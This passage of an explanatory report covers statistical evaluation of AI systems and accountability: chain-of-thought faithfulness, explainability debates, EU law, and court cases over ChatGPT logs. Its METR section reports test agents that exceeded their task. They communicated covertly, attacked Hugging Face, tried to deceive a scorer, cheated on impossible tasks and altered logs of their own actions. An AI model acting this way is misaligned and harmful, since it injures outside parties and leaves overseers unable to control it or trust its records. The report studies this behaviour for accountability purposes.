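Anyone reading these models' reasoning would nearly always learn about the hint, but almost never would from the answer alone. Users of commercial products often see only the answer, because many developers hide the full reasoning. *Lie to Me* also found large differences between models, and in every model family the reasoning was less faithful about hints that applied social pressure than about hints that involved breaking a rule.

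Researchers disagree about whether reasoning is unfaithful if it doesn't mention a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, much as a person can accurately describe the steps of an argument without saying who suggested the conclusion. A model may also mention the hint while checking its work even though the hint didn't influence its answer. The experiments used three small models, with up to 8 billion parameters. Hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" were followed by a randomly chosen wrong option or, if the model's first answer was wrong, sometimes the right one.

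This objection weakens any claim that a model with a 25% mention rate misrepresents its reasoning the other 75% of the time. It also means the 93% for GPT-OSS-120B doesn't prove that its reasoning is faithful. The objection applies less to the gap between reasoning and answers, because that gap concerns what readers see and doesn't depend on a theory of faithfulness.

Because sampling is random, some switches would have happened even without the hint. Suppose a model picks a certain option in 10% of samples without a hint and 40% with one. Up to a quarter of the answers that pick this option with the hint would have been the same without it, and no one can tell which ones by reading them. Researchers can measure the hint's average effect by sampling both versions of the prompt many times, but this doesn't establish that the hint caused any particular answer.

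### Performance or explanation?

If explanations are this unreliable, perhaps evaluators should rely on measured performance instead. Researchers in medical AI have debated this for years, because systems can diagnose disease accurately from scans even when nobody understands how they work.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy should come before explanation. Doctors often use treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still unclear why lithium stabilises mood. If a system that doctors can understand misses more tumours than one they can't, choosing it means more patients die, and London called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". Plausible explanations can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and surrounding tissue from cancer patients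 because they thought this would prevent the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that less drastic surgery worked as well.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion by describing how explanation methods can fail when a doctor has to decide about an individual patient. They advised against requiring explanations and recommended thorough testing, on a developer's own data and data from elsewhere, as a more direct way to achieve the goals explanations are meant to serve. *To explain or not to explain?* gives this caution some support, citing experimental evidence that explanations may not make people more likely to follow a system's predictions and may make wrong predictions harder to spot.

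Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that an accurate system doesn't necessarily make patients healthier. Doctors may ignore a system they don't understand, or misread its output, so a less accurate system they can interpret might do more good. But Hatherley et al. share some of the doubts about explanations added to an opaque system afterwards. For example, a program that highlights the suspicious part of a breast scan gives a doctor who disagrees with the diagnosis little reason to accept it. They also distinguish an explanation of why a system reached a judgment from a justification, which shows that the judgment is good.

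The point about patients is correct, but it supports better testing as much as it supports explanation. A trial could compare recovery rates between patients whose doctors use the opaque system and patients whose doctors use the simpler one. If the opaque system did better, this objection would be much weaker.

Explanations are more useful when a test may have measured the wrong thing. In one case, a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, so fewer of them died. The model's predictions were accurate for patients who received the usual treatment, but a hospital that used them to decide whom to send home would have put asthma patients in danger. Researchers noticed the problem because a simpler model, trained on the same data, had learned the same pattern as a readable rule.

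Fairness to the individual is a separate argument for explanations. *“Just” accuracy?* (2022) holds that when AI helps to decide who receives scarce medical resources, a fair procedure requires an explanation. A patient who doesn't get a bed has a reason to ask why, and the system's overall accuracy doesn't explain that decision. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, also defend explanations while accepting some of the critics' concerns. A review of the debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against every medical AI system that lacks explanations.

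Good test performance is a weaker reason to rely on a general chatbot than on a scan reader. Hospitals can test a scan reader on thousands of scans like those it will read, but a chatbot's users can ask it anything, and their requests change. The hint experiments show that a chatbot's stated reasoning is also a poor substitute for a test. When deciding whether to release a chatbot, a measured rate on realistic prompts is still better evidence than its explanations, which are most useful for finding what the test missed.

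### Legal rights to an explanation

European law gives people a right to an explanation of some individual automated decisions about them. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a person can ask a company for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions. The right mainly covers decisions made without real human involvement that have legal or similarly serious effects.

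The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted this right on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit rating by Dun & Bradstreet. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025), a court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the GDPR by not giving meaningful information about how it reached the rating.

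According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer must be able to understand and challenge the decision. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* summarises what this requires. The company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, but doesn't have to hand over the algorithm. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

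The court also suggested that a company could tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. Someone can check this kind of explanation by changing the data and running the system again. If the system is a language model whose answers vary, a single rerun isn't enough. A company might find that the model refuses an applicant in 60% of runs, but in 20% when the applicant's income is higher and everything else is the same. If the company instead asked the model to explain its refusal, it might get a plausible text that doesn't describe the principles the model applied.

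Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that an organisation bases on the output of certain *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring or education. Unlike the GDPR right, it can apply even when a person makes the final decision.

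It is not entirely clear when people can start using Article 86. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems concerned. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to have applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so a company could argue that no system falls under Article 86 until December 2027. It is uncertain whether a court would agree.

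Neither law gives a general right to an explanation of a bad answer. The Air Canada passenger would probably not have had that right, because the chatbot gave him wrong information but made no decision about him.

### What METR found in the transcripts

An incident in July 2026 shows what counts and transcripts can each contribute. OpenAI was running a cyber security test on tens of thousands of agents that should have had no contact with one another. Some found a way to communicate and went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents joined the attack.

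The share of agents that joined the attack depends on the denominator. It is a few percent of all the agents in the test, 58% of those that used the board, and over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. The last figure best shows how agents behaved when they had the chance to take part, but none of the three shows why they joined.

To find out, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to the test. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' past runs, and 21 in helping other agents. Many expressed more than one of these motives.

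The transcripts also showed that much of the behaviour came from a mistaken belief among the agents. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, and had worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject those answers, so they looked for ways to deceive it, but OpenAI had not set up any such check. Counting messages could not have revealed this mistake.

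The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, so it is hard to attribute their behaviour to a misunderstanding of the rules. One agent declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and another blocked a plan to email a real person. Such objections rarely changed what agents did. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

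These findings are less certain than they would be if people had read the transcripts carefully. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the investigators had only six days on site, so they left most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. The reading agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators had no time to check the classification of the 100 agents in detail, so the 97 is a grader's count with an unknown error rate. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it gave a misleading account.

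The transcripts were not fully reliable either. In about 7% of them, agents had altered the record of some of their own actions. All the alterations METR found were small, obvious tests, but a more skilful one would be harder to detect. A log is strong evidence about one run only if the developer stores it where the agent can't change it.

METR also couldn't test its explanation by experiment. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since locked away, so METR couldn't rerun it with, say, only solvable tasks to see whether the attack would still happen. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's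 planned fixes would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation like this could take weeks or months.

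## What does statistical evaluation change for public accountability?

A developer is accountable if it has to answer for its model's behaviour to someone who can judge the answer and impose consequences, such as a court, a regulator or a customer with a contract. Publishing a system card doesn't by itself make a developer accountable, because the developer chooses which questions to answer and a bad result doesn't have to lead to any consequences.

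A rate helps because a developer can commit to it before release and others can check afterwards whether it held. "Fewer than 20 replies in 100,000 will contain an invented source" can turn out to be false, unlike "We take invented sources seriously." Checking the rate requires a count of all the replies as well as the bad ones, and usually only the developer has the logs. A user who publishes a transcript can rarely find out how many other conversations went the same way.

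### Limits that can turn out to be wrong

In OpenAI's study of deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues made a commitment of this kind by registering the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% (one case in 33,000) or more. They also wrote that errors as large as the one in their calculator hacking forecast limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form, an admission they would not have had to make if they had described their tests only in general terms.

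A limit also needs a rule for borderline results. Suppose the limit is 20 invented sources per 100,000 replies, and an inspector draws 100,000 independent replies and counts the cases. With a 5% chance of error in each direction, the count supports these conclusions:

| Cases in 100,000 replies | What the inspector can conclude |
|---|---|
| 12 or fewer | The rate is below the limit |
| 13 to 28 | Neither |
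| 29 or more | The rate is above the limit |

A developer with 28 cases passes if the regulator has to prove a breach, but one with only 13 fails if it has to prove compliance. With a million replies, the range of inconclusive rates would shrink to about 18 to 22 per 100,000.

Who bears the burden of proof also affects how much data is collected. A developer presumed compliant benefits from a small sample, while one who has to prove compliance has a reason to pay for a large one. For serious harms, it makes more sense to put the burden on the developer, who also has the logs.

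### Twenty million ChatGPT logs

A copyright case in New York shows how hard it can be for outsiders to get the denominator of a rate, here the total number of outputs. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and the court now handles its case together with four others from news publishers. The parties disagree about how often ChatGPT *regurgitates* the publishers' articles, or repeats them word for word, among other questions. In a July 2026 motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) count at least 14 earlier motions and 11 hearings over their attempts to get evidence about OpenAI's data.

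They first asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million. According to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, the 20 million were 0.5% of OpenAI's logs, which implies a total of 4 billion. Lee also writes that OpenAI had preserved tens of billions, so even the size of the population is unclear to outsiders. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the 20 million were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business, education and API customers.

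OpenAI had relied on *Cochran's formula* in proposing how to sample, as Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, in her *Order* of 7 November 2025, points out. The formula gives the sample size n needed to estimate a rate p with a margin of error e:

n = z² × p(1 − p) / e², with z = 1.96

Estimating a rate near 50% with a margin of one percentage point takes a sample of only about 9,600. Rare behaviour needs far more. If the rate is 1.2 per million, 20 million conversations give a margin of about 40% of the rate, and 120 million give about 16%. A margin of 10% of the rate would take 320 million.

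In October 2025 OpenAI changed its position and, according to Lee, wanted to search the sample for keywords and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' works, because it considered the rest irrelevant and private. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million conversations, OpenAI (2025) objected, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. The courts held that conversations without any copied text were also relevant, because they bear on whether ChatGPT's output competes with the originals.

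OpenAI has since relied heavily on the conversations it had called irrelevant. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 4 September, reports that its expert found 24 verbatim cases in the 20 million logs, a rate of 0.00012%. Almost all the conversations in that denominator contain no copied text. If the court had accepted the keyword search, the publishers would have had to accept the denominator without being able to check it.

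### What 24 cases in 20 million can show

If the conversations are independent, the 95% Wilson interval for 24 cases in 20 million is about 0.8 to 1.8 per million. The sample is large enough to show that verbatim copying is rare among the surviving consumer conversations, provided the expert's search caught most of it. Sampling error matters less here than the choice of denominator.

Most people don't use ChatGPT to read the news. If one conversation in 1,000 were related to the publishers' articles, there would be 20,000 such conversations, and 24 cases would be 0.12% of them, a thousand times the rate OpenAI reports. This higher rate would show how often the problem occurs when someone asks ChatGPT about an article, whereas OpenAI's rate also depends on how often people ask. Neither rate counts close paraphrases, which the publishers also complain about.

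OpenAI adds that the publishers' own experts found similarly low rates, from 0.00011% for the Times and the Daily News group down to 0.000002% for The Intercept. But 0.000002% of 20 million conversations is 0.4 of a conversation, so either The Intercept's expert used a different denominator or the figure is wrong. The brief's argument lists the percentages without the counts or denominators needed to tell which.

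OpenAI's expert also tested the models with prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no regurgitation in over 68,000 outputs. By the rule of three, this puts an upper limit of about 0.0044% on the rate for such prompts. That limit is 37 times the rate in the logs, so the result adds little to the evidence from the logs. It is even weaker evidence about how many articles the models can reproduce. If each article is either always or never regurgitated, finding none among 710 is compatible with up to 0.42% of all articles being reproducible. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, the publishers are suing over 10.8 million works, and 0.42% of those is about 45,000.

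Experts for three of the publisher groups tried much harder to extract text, using over 250 million prompts and special model settings. OpenAI stresses that they extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' works, and on average under 4.4% of the text of each. Those are fair points about ordinary use, but 2.6% of even one million works would be 26,000, so the publishers could present the same result in their brief as a large number.

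### When the developer controls the sample

The News Plaintiffs argue that nobody should rely on the sample of 20 million conversations. They accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations after the Times sued, including ones that users had deleted or had chosen not to save. They also object that OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the conversations originally selected. Over a million were replaced because they no longer existed, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. In the plaintiffs' view, this left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched articles from the web. OpenAI denies violating the court's preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search its logs (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*).

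The replacements alone are unlikely to overturn OpenAI's result. If the missing tenth had contained verbatim copying ten times as often as the rest, the true rate would still be very small, at about 1.9 times the measured one. The deletions matter more because a sample of the surviving conversations can't show what the deleted ones contained, and people who turn off their chat history may use ChatGPT differently from people who don't.

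The sample OpenAI first handed over in December 2025 contained over 19 billion redactions made by its software, about a thousand per conversation, and the court called the data "unusable". A version with fewer redactions followed in January. Outsiders who receive logs therefore need enough unredacted text to apply their definition, as well as the right number of conversations.

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample and to find that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" regurgitation, or would have if OpenAI had kept and produced them properly. Such a finding would be a penalty for making measurement impossible, not a measurement. The penalty would be useful because a company with damaging logs could otherwise gain by losing them. But the court might presume a high rate when the real one was low, so it matters whether OpenAI broke the order.

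In March 2026 Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before it introduced a filter against regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). A rate measured after the filter was introduced is weak evidence of how much copying happened earlier. When Rijo reported on the case on 2 November 2026, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could decide some or all of the claims without a trial.

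### Getty's watermarks

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the English High Court had to consider how often an AI model produced a particular output without having a usable rate. Getty, which licenses photographs, complained that Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, sometimes produced images with imitations of Getty's watermark. The judgment of 4 November 2025 (Smith, 2025) discusses the "incidence" of these watermarks for over 30 pages before turning to whether they infringed Getty's trade marks.

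According to Kangxin's *Getty Images v Stability*, Stability argued that Getty had to show watermarks appearing "in the wild" and not just in response to "contrived" prompts. Getty could measure how often its own prompts produced watermarks, but that didn't show how often real users in Britain typed similar prompts.

The newsletter realsafety says that nobody could determine exactly how often watermarks would appear, because Stable Diffusion's output is random. Anyone can get around the randomness by running a prompt 1,000 times and counting the watermarks. It is harder to find out which prompts people used, because they can download the model and run it on their own computers, and no central log records what they type. Outsiders can therefore measure the model's response to any prompt they like, which they can do less freely with ChatGPT, but they can't calculate an overall rate for the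 downloaded copies because nobody knows how many prompts people have run on them.

Getty won narrowly on this point anyway. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* describes the infringements as limited to specific watermarks from early versions of the model, and an article on Mondaq calls them "historic and extremely limited". So a court can use individual outputs to find that a company broke the law, without knowing an exact rate. A rate would matter more for deciding how much harm the watermarks did or whether a later version had fixed the problem.

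Individual outputs had already led Stability to block the prompts that produced Getty's examples before the judgment, which is partly why Getty dropped its claim about copied pictures. Smith records that the block gave Getty most of what it could have won on that claim. The block doesn't show how often other prompts produce similar pictures. On 16 December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on a different issue, whether the model itself counts as an infringing copy.

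### What the rules require

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, does require a rate. It applies to software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must have checked the software within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary that includes *impact ratios* by sex and by race or ethnicity. For software that selects candidates, the ratio is:

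impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose the software passes 200 of 500 men (40%) and 90 of 300 women (30%). The impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. Under a common rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

It doesn't require an interval either. The 95% interval for this ratio of 0.75 is about 0.61 to 0.92, so the true ratio could be on either side of 0.8. An employer with a tenth as many candidates and the same percentages would also publish 0.75, but its interval would be about 0.39 to 1.43, and the data could not show which group the software favoured. The auditor is independent but normally works with past data from employers that used the software, and may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of that data.

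Few employers seem to publish audit reports. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) found reports from 18 of 391 employers. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software plays a big enough part in decisions to be covered. Outsiders can't tell a violation from an exemption. New York State's comptroller later criticised the city's enforcement. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible problems among the same companies. The published ratios may also make the software look better than it is, since an employer with a bad ratio has more reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

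The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it define levels of risk and forecast when their models will reach the next one, and others can check these forecasts. They must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but can do so in words, so the code doesn't require a behaviour rate or a confidence interval. It calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions.

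The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to independent sampling by requiring signatories to give the AI Office at least five random inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five outputs help officials see what a test looked like, but they are too few to verify a rate. If none of the five shows the behaviour being measured, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is still 45%. The AI Office can ask for more, but it would need thousands to check most of the rates in this field.

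Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, but an audit duty does not by itself produce a rate, a confidence interval or an independent sample. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its own safety plan without sampling any of the model's outputs. If the plan contains a numerical limit and the auditor can sample the logs, the same audit could test whether the limit held.

### Objections to accountability by averages

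An overall rate can hide harm concentrated in a small group. Suppose a model gives bad medical advice in 20% of its replies to people who write in a certain dialect and 1% of its replies to everyone else. If that dialect accounts for 5% of replies, the overall rate is about 2%. Reporting a rate for each group reveals this only if there is enough data. A random sample of 2,000 replies would include about 100 in the dialect, and 20 bad ones would give a confidence interval of 13% to 29%. For a group that accounts for 0.5% of replies, two bad ones in ten would give 6% to 51%. The evaluator can draw extra replies from small groups and then reweight them, which is better than leaving the groups out, an omission Local Law 144 allows. This conflicts with privacy, though, because logs without personal details may no longer show who belongs to which group.

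Critics also complain that a tiny percentage can make a large number of harms seem acceptable. OpenAI's rate of 0.00012% for verbatim copying would mean about 12,000 cases across ten billion conversations. Printing the expected number of cases next to the rate would address this complaint. Developers may object that any product with a billion users will have alarming totals. That objection has some merit, since a total can't show whether the product is safer than an alternative.

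Limits also give developers an incentive to lower the measured rate without improving the model. A filter that blocks exact copies may let through copies with a few words changed, so a developer could meet a limit on verbatim copying while the model still produced near copies. A developer could also lower the measured rate by making its monitor less sensitive, or by adding trivial conversations to the total. If the added conversations double the total, the rate halves while the number of victims stays the same.

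Regulators can partly defend against each of these by requiring results under more than one definition, having outsiders label a random sample that includes unflagged replies, and tracking totals as well as rates. These measures don't remove the temptation, but having no limit is also a problem, because a developer can then call any result acceptable.

The objection that statistics exclude the public is harder to answer. A customer with a screenshot can take part in an argument about what a chatbot did, but may have no reply when the company cites a rate and a confidence interval. The experiments on lay readers suggest that plainer reporting helps, but it doesn't give the customer a way to check the rate.

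One remedy is to let people file bad answers with a regulator, who would define what counts as a similar case and require the developer to count such cases in a random sample of its logs. Something like this may have happened in the New York case. According to the News Plaintiffs, soon after the Times sued, OpenAI searched part of its logs for the examples attached to the newspaper's complaint. In that case, however, OpenAI itself chose whether to search and what to disclose.

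The public can also contribute evidence through incident reports, which reveal harms that no evaluator thought to define. However, these reports are poor evidence of trends. If reports rise from 50 to 100 in a year while the number of conversations triples, the number of reports per conversation has fallen by a third. Publicity can also increase the number of reports without any change in the model. Regulators should therefore use incident reports to decide which harms to measure, and then measure how often they occur using conversation logs.

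### Who else could draw the sample?

Sheahan and Carroll propose that developers check public collections of volunteered conversations against their own private data, as OpenAI did with WildChat. Outsiders could then use the public collection knowing roughly how far to trust it, but they would still depend on the developer for that check.

The New York court found another compromise, which combined a random sample, the removal of personal details, and an order restricting who could see the data. A regulator could use the same arrangement without a lawsuit, but it would have to specify the sample before the developer searched the logs and require the developer to keep the logs until the work was finished.

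In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let third-party evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. They could solve much of the denominator problem, but only if they can draw their own random samples from complete logs, including those of internal agents, and count what is missing. Evaluators who see only the transcripts a company selects can describe those cases but can't calculate a rate.

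Evaluators also need to be able to publish the count, denominator and definition without the company's approval. For example, Anthropic could edit METR's summary of its Opus 5.5 tests. An evaluator with permanent access would have more time than the six days METR's investigators spent at OpenAI, but would depend more on the company's goodwill. A contract that guarantees access for a fixed period, whatever the evaluator publishes, would reduce that dependence.
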